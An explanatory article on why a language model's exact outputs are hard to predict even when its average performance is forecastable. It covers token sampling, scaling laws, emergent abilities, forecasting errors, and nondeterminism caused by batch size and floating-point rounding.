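# Why a language model's specific outputs are hard to predict, and what that means for high-stakes use

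## What it means to predict a language model's output

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers can forecast fairly well how good a new model will be on average, but even they often cannot predict what it will write in reply to a particular request. People who call these systems unpredictable may mean different things by the word.

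### How a model produces a reply

A model works with tokens, which are units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of making them. A program starts with single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats the process. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab", so "ab" becomes one unit. After many rounds, most of the common words are single tokens, and the vocabulary holds on the order of ten thousand tokens.

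The model then runs in a loop. It takes the context, which is all the text so far (instructions, conversation, documents and its own output), and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token and adds it to the context, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. For example, if a reply so far reads "I am so", a model might give "sorry" a probability of 0.97 and spread the rest over "very", "deeply" and thousands of other tokens. After "sorry" is added, the probabilities of "for", "to" and "about" might be closer together. The loop ends when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

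*AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, describes two basic ways to pick the next token. The software can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw a token at random according to the probabilities, perhaps after adjusting them with a setting such as temperature. Most deployed models generate text one token at a time. The main exception that Baptista and colleagues discuss is the diffusion model, which works on a whole stretch of text at once.

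Each token in the context changes the probabilities of every token after it, so a single different word early on can lead to a quite different reply. Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning is also generated token by token.

### The arithmetic of exact wording

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, start from this formula, where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the reply:

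P(y₁ … y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁ … y_N₋₁)

Suppose a fairly confident model writes a 100-token reply, which is only a short paragraph, and at each step its most likely token has probability 0.8, whatever has come before. The chance that random sampling picks the most likely token all 100 times is 0.8 to the power of 100, or about 2 in 10 billion. Under these assumptions no other 100-token reply is more likely, so even the best possible guess at the exact words will practically always be wrong.

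Compare a question with a one-word answer, such as the capital of France. If the model answers "Paris" 99% of the time, anyone who guesses "Paris" has predicted the exact output and will be right 99 times in 100. Nothing about the machinery has changed. The reply is shorter and the question leaves less room. (With 0.99 at every step, a 100-token reply would still follow its likeliest path only 37% of the time.)

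The figure of 0.8 is an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. Yang and colleagues measured something close to the real quantity in Llama-2 and Llama-3, two older families of open models. Their measure was the effective number of plausible next tokens, meaning the number of equally likely options that would carry the same uncertainty. Training a model to follow instructions and behave safely cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes by a factor of ten at the start of replies, from about 12 to 1.2. The number also tended to fall as a reply went on.

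Suppose, as a rough exercise, that 1.2 held for 100 tokens. The effective number of different replies would be 1.2 to the power of 100, or around 80 million. If every step were a choice between two tokens, 1.2 would correspond to a probability of about 0.955 for the likelier one, and the single likeliest reply would appear about once in 100 attempts. That is far higher than 2 in 10 billion but still low, and at 300 tokens it falls to one in a million. Real replies are less uniform, with long runs of near-certain tokens and a few open choices, so the odds must differ by many orders of magnitude from one request to another.

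### Five things one might predict

Exact wording is only one possible target. Take a request for a short condolence note to a colleague whose father has died.

| What one predicts | The question, for the condolence note |
|---|---|
| Exact words | Which sentences will the model write? |
| Content | Will the note mention the father and offer help? |
| Kind of behaviour | Will the model write a sympathetic note, or will it refuse, or make a joke? |
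| Rate over many prompts | Of 10,000 such requests, how many will it refuse? |
| Average performance | How well will it score over a broad set of writing tasks? |

Exact prediction, meaning a forecast of the words, is almost impossible here. "I am so sorry" is a reasonable guess for the opening, but the words after it are too hard to guess. Behavioural prediction only forecasts the kind of thing the model will do. A prediction that a current model will write a kind, grammatical note is almost certain to be correct.

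Some test results support that confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's own account of its testing, reports a test using requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused 0% of them without standing instructions and 0.34% with those of the claude.ai website. A condolence note is less sensitive than most of these requests. The test left out the additional filters that Anthropic runs in production, which also block some harmless requests, so users may be turned away slightly more often than the figures suggest.

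Content is a level of prediction between wording and behaviour, and it can be much easier to predict than wording. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, so a forecaster who knew only the prompt could have guessed "river" and usually been right. Yet only 118 of the roughly 281,000 possible pairs of answers were identical word for word, about one in 2,400. None of the duplicated answers was longer than 55 words, and three one-sentence river metaphors accounted for 93 of the 118 pairs.

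*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) includes samples from two versions of the open model OLMo 3 that express the same idea with hardly a shared phrase. One has the river "carving canyons in the silent stone of our memories", and the other has it "carving its path through the bedrock of memory". The river figure pools 15 models, which makes exact matches rarer than they would be within one model. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so content will often be harder to guess than it was here.

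Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on messages of sympathy in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They collected Reddit posts by people seeking support, had models and humans reply, and labeled each stretch of text with one of ten "tactics", such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the person's situation or giving advice. They then searched for an order of tactics that fitted as many model replies as possible. The template they found opens with an optional expression of feeling, restates and validates what the person wrote, and goes on to advice and information, with reassurance in between.

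A template for the structure of replies to strangers in distress matched 83–90% of replies from three models and 40% of replies by human writers. Because the template had been fitted to those replies, it was then tested on newer models and a further 1,000 posts, where it matched 60–83% of model replies and 6% of human ones. The template is loose, because it allows repeats and optional parts, and replying to a stranger in distress is a different task from writing a note to a colleague. Still, a forecaster could predict the plan of such a message quite well without predicting a single full sentence correctly.

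A rate is a different sort of forecast because it covers many prompts. It predicts the response to a single prompt well only when it is close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic's 0.34% refusal rate justifies near-certainty that the model will answer the next request of that type. If the model refused half of those requests, even a precise rate would predict each response no better than a coin toss, unless one also knew which half. Average performance is broader still, combining results across many tasks and many ways of succeeding. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this broad performance improves predictably as developers build larger models, while single outputs stay hard to predict even for a fixed input.

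### Unpredictable, random, unexplained, unreliable

The words "unpredictable", "random", "unexplained" and "unreliable" mean different things, but they are easy to confuse, perhaps because all four can apply to a language model at once. An output is unpredictable if nobody can say beforehand what it will be, random if chance plays a part in producing it, and unexplained if nobody can give the reasons for it. A system is unreliable if it often fails at its job.

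Someone watching a program multiply two 40-digit numbers could not name the digits of the answer before the program prints them. The program is unpredictable in that sense, even though it involves no chance, uses a method taught in school, and is always right.

A website that draws one of ten stock greetings by lot is random. What matters about its output is perfectly predictable, namely that it will be a greeting, and there is nothing to explain and nothing to go wrong. (Chance always makes something unpredictable, here the wording, but it may be something nobody cares about.)

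An output can be predictable even if nobody can explain it. For example, nobody can state the rule that a neural network applies to the pixels when it reads clear handwritten digits. But the same image always gets the same, correct answer, so anyone who can read the digit can predict the output.

A stopped clock is unreliable, but one can predict its reading with certainty. The reading involves no chance and has a simple explanation, such as a dead battery. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes forecasting AI behaviour as a research field, makes the more general point that a system that always produces the worst possible result is completely predictable. Predictability therefore cannot be the only thing one wants from a system.

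The paper also uses the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring its parcel to distinguish explanation from prediction. Engineers may well find out afterwards why it failed, but the important question for anyone deciding whether to send the robot is whether the failure could have been predicted.

### Predictable to whom

The multiplication example invites an objection: the product is unpredictable only to someone without a calculator. That is correct, and it applies to language models too. Predictability is relative to a predictor and to what that predictor knows. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into a definition, which in its simpler form reads:

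Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the input, s the AI system and u the user. V is the property being forecast, such as whether the answer is correct or safe, and v is its actual value. The forecaster p̂ gives a probability for each possible value of V, and S is a penalty for bad forecasts. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. F_b is the family of forecasters that can be built within a budget b of computing power, data and time. E is the average over inputs, users and outcomes. Unpredictability, Q, is therefore the average penalty of the best forecaster in F_b.

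Either chance or a limited computing budget can keep Q above zero. If an event's true probability is 0.7, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no amount of computing power can improve. For a system without any randomness, some computable forecaster gets a perfect score, but finding it may be intractable, which would make the system predictable in principle but not in practice.

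The paper's example of six self-driving cars shows the role of the forecaster. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a formula with one variable forecasts them well, and a passenger with a map can tell which trips to avoid. For cars C and D, the formula must also include fog. The failures of E and F follow no pattern that such a formula can capture. The average does not distinguish these cars, though most passengers would prefer A to F.

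Knowing the context matters in the same way. Anthropic also gave Claude Fable 5.1 requests for harmful help. It responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them with no standing instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions used on claude.ai. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times higher without the instructions. A forecaster who knows which set-up is running can use the rate for that set-up, but one who sees only the user's request has to average over the two. Timing matters too, because it is easier to filter a finished reply than to predict it before the model has run.

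The paper's definition covers properties such as correctness and safety, and explicitly does not require predicting the full text. If V is the exact wording of the output, Q will be high for nearly any open-ended request, but if V is whether the model writes a sympathetic note, Q will be close to zero for the same model and prompt.

People already give language models small tasks and are sometimes surprised by the output. They now have to decide whether those surprises are a reason not to delegate important tasks, such as approving loans or acting on medical records.

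## Why averages can be predicted when single outputs cannot

Suppose a model answers 90% of a certain kind of question correctly. Nobody can be sure whether its next answer will be correct, but if it answers 10,000 such questions and the outcomes are independent, its score will almost certainly fall between 89% and 91%.

### What averaging does

The score is steady because good and bad luck on different questions mostly cancel. For n independent questions with success rate p, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed average and p, is

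√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.9, this gives a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for one question and 0.3 percentage points for the average over 10,000. The average varies a hundred times less than a single answer, but averaging doesn't make any single answer easier to predict.

The standard error of 0.3 percentage points assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose all 10,000 questions concern one country's tax code, and a single rule affects many of the answers. If the model has that rule wrong, it will tend to get all of those answers wrong. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two outcomes would raise the standard error to 3 percentage points, and adding more questions would hardly reduce it. An average also doesn't show whether the model fails the same questions every time, and it is little help with failures that happen once in 100,000 questions.

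The calculation treats the 90% rate as known. Developers can find an existing model's rate by testing it, but they have to forecast the rate of a model that nobody has trained yet. In that forecast, luck in the choice of questions is a small part of the uncertainty.

### Scaling laws

Developers forecast a measure called loss best. To compute it, they run the model on text it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, one given 0.1 adds 2.30, and one given 0.99 adds only 0.01, so a lower loss means better predictions.

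Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so most of the random variation cancels out. It also falls when the probability of the right token rises, say from 0.1 to 0.2, even if the model still ranks another token first.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls in a regular way as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training data or the compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training. (The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.) Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such a relation a scaling law. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a common form:

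L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. Developers estimate the other three numbers from small pilot runs. No amount of compute can bring the loss below L∞, because text is not fully predictable. Even a perfect reader could not know whether "I am so" will continue with "sorry" or "tired". The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, and for language models it is small. If α were 0.05, doubling the compute would cut the part of the loss above L∞ by about 3%, and ten times the compute would cut it by 11%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the gain from doubling the model or the dataset as only a few percent.

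The best-known forecast of this kind concerns GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate. Errors can be very small when the predicted models are closer in size to those used to fit the curve. In one test in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026), researchers fitted an existing formula to models with 30 to 100 million parameters and predicted the loss of models with 200 million, with an average error of 0.39%.

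Such accuracy requires care, however. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* points out that uncertainty grows with distance from the pilot runs, and that changing the data or the training method can change the curve. Accuracy also depends on the shape of the curve used. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares two forecasts for Pythia, a family of open models, on passages from a standard test. The average error in predicting the larger models' loss was 22% with a curve that had no floor, and 6% with one that levelled off at a minimum loss.

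Developers also have to tune their pilot models properly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best for each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not recover a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but gave weak forecasts, and it became accurate only with 256. They also recount that Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data. A 2022 study by another team found that the two should grow at the same rate, but by then developers had trained several large models on too little text.

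### Four claims from 2022

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic examined both the success of scaling laws and the surprises people kept encountering in practice. The first of their four claims about large generative models was that general performance improves smoothly with scale. Loss falls predictably, and results across many tasks tend to improve on average. Their second claim was that specific abilities can nevertheless appear abruptly.

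Their other two claims were that, in use, a model's inputs and outputs are both open-ended. Because inputs are open-ended, an ability, including a harmful one, may stay unknown until someone happens to try the right prompt. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on the language model GPT-3, found that they could steer it into discussing any topic.

One explanation of how smooth and abrupt change can coexist compares daily weather with seasonal averages. In January, people in London can't know whether it will rain on 14 July, but they do know that July will be warmer. The comparison fits single outputs well but fits abilities that appear abruptly less well, because daily weather varies around an average that people already know from earlier years, whereas an ability may be missing from every small model and present in the first large one.

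The clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect 80%. DeepMind's model Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. All versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

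All of this is consistent with a smooth scaling law. As Ganguli and colleagues put it, any specific task is a tiny slice of what a model can produce. Suppose a skill matters for one token in every 100,000. If the probability of the right token in those places rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the model goes from usually wrong to usually right, but its average loss falls by only 0.00002, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

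### Are the jumps real?

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and leading models have long been able to do three-digit sums easily, but the debate over how such skills emerge has continued. Sceptics argue that many of the jumps result from how researchers score answers. A sum is marked correct only if every digit is correct. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently of the others, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole sums correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% on single digits. That is still a large improvement, but it no longer looks like the sudden appearance of a new skill.

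Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this cannot be the whole explanation. They repeated the same training many times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the parameters' starting values. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed.

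As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size, as is usual, would probably see what looked like a sudden breakthrough, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck. The one real threshold was at a much smaller size, below which no run succeeded.

Their experiment on MMLU used an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last layers with random values and retrained it on different mixtures of news and exam questions, 80 times per mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format. The other group scored 25% or more. A model three times as large reliably scored at about chance level or better on the same mixture.

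The split remained when Zhao and colleagues scored the exam questions by loss, which gives partial credit, instead of as right or wrong. The training losses of the 80 runs, by contrast, had a smooth distribution with a single peak. A forecaster could therefore have predicted any one run's training loss closely without knowing which group that run would join.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that learned it did so abruptly, at a different point in training for each seed, and larger models learned it earlier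 on average.

Each jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that controls which earlier tokens feed into the next prediction. Copying the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence that the change in attention caused the jump, although the models were small and the tasks simple.

If these results carry over to large models, the success rate across many training runs would be fairly predictable. But developers usually train their largest model only once, so whether it learns a skill near the limit of what a model of that size can learn would depend partly on luck. Both studies found that larger models learn a given skill in more of their runs, so luck probably matters little for skills well within that limit.

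### From loss to test scores

Customers care about what a model can do, and loss is only a rough guide to that. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) traces step by step how compute relates to scores on twelve multiple-choice tests, using five model families.

They began with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a test of science questions, this probability rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the listed answer options and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one, the share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to 40%. Finally, they marked each question right or wrong according to the model's top choice, and the correlation weakened further.

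Wrong answers make a model's multiple-choice score harder to predict. If the correct answer to a four-option question has probability 0.4, a model that picks its most probable option will be right when the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong when one of them has 0.5. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of each tempting wrong answer as well as that of the correct one.

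Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects do not cancel out over a long test. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.4 on each of 1,000 questions. The score is 100% if the remaining probability is always spread evenly over the wrong options, and 0% if one wrong option always has probability 0.5. Adding questions reduces random variation in the score, but it cannot correct a forecast that leaves out something the score depends on.

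Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that test scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse as loss improved, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the set-up. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used different models and a different number of answer options.

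The 39% comes from one set of experiments and may not hold generally. Lourie, Hu and Cho expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulty, and there has been progress since. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts test scores directly from compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. The network has an advantage because it uses the scores that a model reached earlier in training.

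Researchers also disagree about whether two models with the same loss have the same abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that they do, as long as the training data is the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. Both findings can be true, since models with the same loss may differ in many other ways, including the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this stage leads to large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute.

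*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 forum post, described an earlier and cruder attempt at forecasting that did not use loss. It tested whether tasks that had improved a lot from one model to the next would improve a lot again, and found a correlation of about zero. Commenters objected that the smaller models had scored near chance on many of the tasks, so some of the "improvement" was noise. The post is weak evidence that progress is unpredictable in general, but it shows that recent gains on a single task were a poor predictor of the next ones.

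### Forecasting scores by date

Forecasts of loss have therefore been accurate, at least when developers keep the method fixed and tune it well. Forecasts of particular skills have been much less accurate, and forecasts of when models will reach a given score have also been poor. A scaling law relates loss to compute, but forecasting a score for the end of a given year also requires assumptions about how much compute developers will buy, how far their methods will improve, and how both will affect the score.

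In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He included his own, most of which he made after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
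| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

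Todd's forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most, but still far too low. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, missed by more than AI experts did. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, but came closer.

Researchers also misjudged the timing of a single event. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

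Although the quantities in the table are all aggregates, averaging did not help because most of the forecasts depended on the same unknown, the overall pace of progress. Todd explains that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He often assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. When all forecasters underestimate the same thing, their errors are in the same direction, like the failures on the tax questions, and averaging over more forecasters does not remove them.

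He also blames the mistaken assumption that scores rise by a fixed number of points. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects 12% to follow 10% will predict scores that are much too low after only a few steps.

One person selected these forecasts from a single period, and in a period when progress slowed, the same methods might have produced forecasts that were too high. Some forecasts also held up. Todd predicted a task length of 6 hours by the end of 2026, which still looked about right in October, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

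## Random sampling, and why removing it does not make outputs foreseeable

The most obvious reason a single output is hard to predict is that software usually picks each token partly at random. Engineers can remove this randomness, which slows the model somewhat but ensures that the same request always gets the same reply. Even then, nobody knows what the reply will be until the model has produced it once.

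### Temperature, top-p and seeds

A model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities, using this formula, where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, which raises the first token's probability to 87%.

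| Score | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 67% | 87% |
| 1 | 31% | 24% | 12% |
| 0 | 19% | 9% | 2% |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature, but a lower temperature gives more of the probability to the top token. At 0.1, the top token has more than 99.99%. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

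Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example reach 91%, so the third cannot be picked and the probabilities of the first two rise to 73% and 27%. In a real vocabulary, thousands of very unlikely tokens can together have a noticeable probability, and top-p stops the software from occasionally picking one of them.

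The draws come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so even sampling at a high temperature can be repeatable. SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, has a mode for repeatable sampling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains that the software derives a random-looking number for each token from the seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The added numbers are distributed so that each token is picked as often as its probability requires.

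One random draw can largely determine the content of several paragraphs. Suppose someone asks a model whether to accept a job offer, and "Yes" and "No" are about equally likely as the first word. The model will probably go on to give reasons for whichever answer is drawn.

Greedy decoding makes this choice without randomness, but it doesn't always find the most likely reply. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely continuations, while "No" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding picks "Yes" and produces a reply with an overall probability of 0.06, even though the only reply that starts with "No" has a probability of 0.4.

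Users of some leading models can't choose greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a developer sets the temperature to a non-default value. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* states that the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. OpenAI has offered a seed setting, but a user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated and that it never guaranteed identical outputs.

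### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score rather than sampling at random. The same request can still get different replies because the scores vary slightly between runs.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds along the way. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that holds only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078, and the computer rounds anything in between to one of the two. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043 and then 1.0043, which is more than halfway to 1.0078, so it rounds up. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, it rounds down to 1, and does so again after adding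 0.0027. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same answer for these numbers, though not for all numbers.

A model's scores come from very long sums, so the order of addition matters all the time. The many cores of a GPU, the type of chip that most models run on, can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the operations that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) therefore argues that core timing, a common explanation for why the order of addition changes between two runs of the same request, is mostly not the cause.

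The number of requests that the server handles together, called the batch size, changes with how many other people are using the server at that moment, which no individual user can know or control. When a batch is large, each core can add up whole sums by itself. When it is small, this would leave some cores with nothing to do, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives them to different cores and combines the partial results. The computer then adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds differently.

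*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways a server's circumstances affect the sums. For example, a server may reuse stored results from earlier in a conversation, which can change how it groups the numbers.

Rounding errors usually don't change the text, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two replies to the same question that were identical until one continued with "have" and the other with "know". In the first run, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In the second, "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%.

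The gap in the second run is surprisingly large for a rounding error. By the temperature formula, the gap corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two scores, which is the spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them would explain the whole gap.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give more systematic evidence that near-ties are responsible. They ran a small model, TinyLlama, on the same prompts in two 16-bit formats. On the 59 prompts where the outputs differed, the median gap between the two highest scores where they diverged was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties in bfloat16. On comparable prompts where the outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9.

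### How much the outputs vary

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. There were 80 distinct versions among the 1,000 replies, each of which was 1,000 tokens long. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

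Both are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. But more divergences followed, and a few are enough to produce 80 texts, since seven independent choices between two tokens could produce 128. The most common reply appeared 78 times, so someone who had seen all 80 texts and always predicted that one would have been right 7.8% of the time. This is far better than the chance of predicting sampled text of that length, but still poor for a setting many people believe to be deterministic.

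Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running small models with greedy decoding in 12 hardware settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of math competition problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, it was zero.

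AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.04 points, because changes on individual problems largely cancelled out. Models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. A long chain of reasoning gives more opportunities for a near-tie between the top two tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that these tokens were often very close in reasoning models. The length of the reasoning also varied, with a standard deviation across settings of about 9,000 tokens per problem for the DeepSeek model on AIME'24.

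Wording changes much more often than the result does. Xin and colleagues gave models 1,319 school-level maths problems at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding and keeping everything else the same. Du and colleagues compared the code a model wrote when run in two number formats, and checked whether it passed the tests.

| Model and task | What changed | Text differed | Result differed |
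|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths (Xin and colleagues) | Server load | 60% of problems | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, maths (Xin and colleagues) | Server load | 37% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code (Du and colleagues) | Number format | 74% | 2.4% |

The average hardly moved. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved between 93.7% and 94.0% of the problems at all three loads, although its answer changed on 33 of them. If those problems had been loan applications, the outcome of about one in 40 would have depended on how busy the server was. (Real applications might of course be more or less sensitive than school maths.)

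The effect can also be much larger than in the table. When Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B maths problems instead of programming tasks, switching the number format changed whether its answer was correct on 19% of them. The two results are not directly comparable, because a new format, unlike a change in load, affects the rounding of nearly every number, and Qwen2.5-3B is much smaller than the two models Xin and colleagues used.

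### What deterministic serving costs

Software can solve the batch-size problem by adding the numbers in the same order no matter how many requests the server is handling. Engineers call such software batch-invariant. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

The batch-invariant software was slower, however. In a speed test with a smaller model, standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and one with an improved attention routine took 42. SGLang's version was on average 34% slower than its normal mode when LMSYS released it, and its developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

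The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant routines cut the number of tokens a server can produce per second by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower routines, which cut the batch's speed by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators have mostly used deterministic modes for debugging and verification rather than for ordinary customers.

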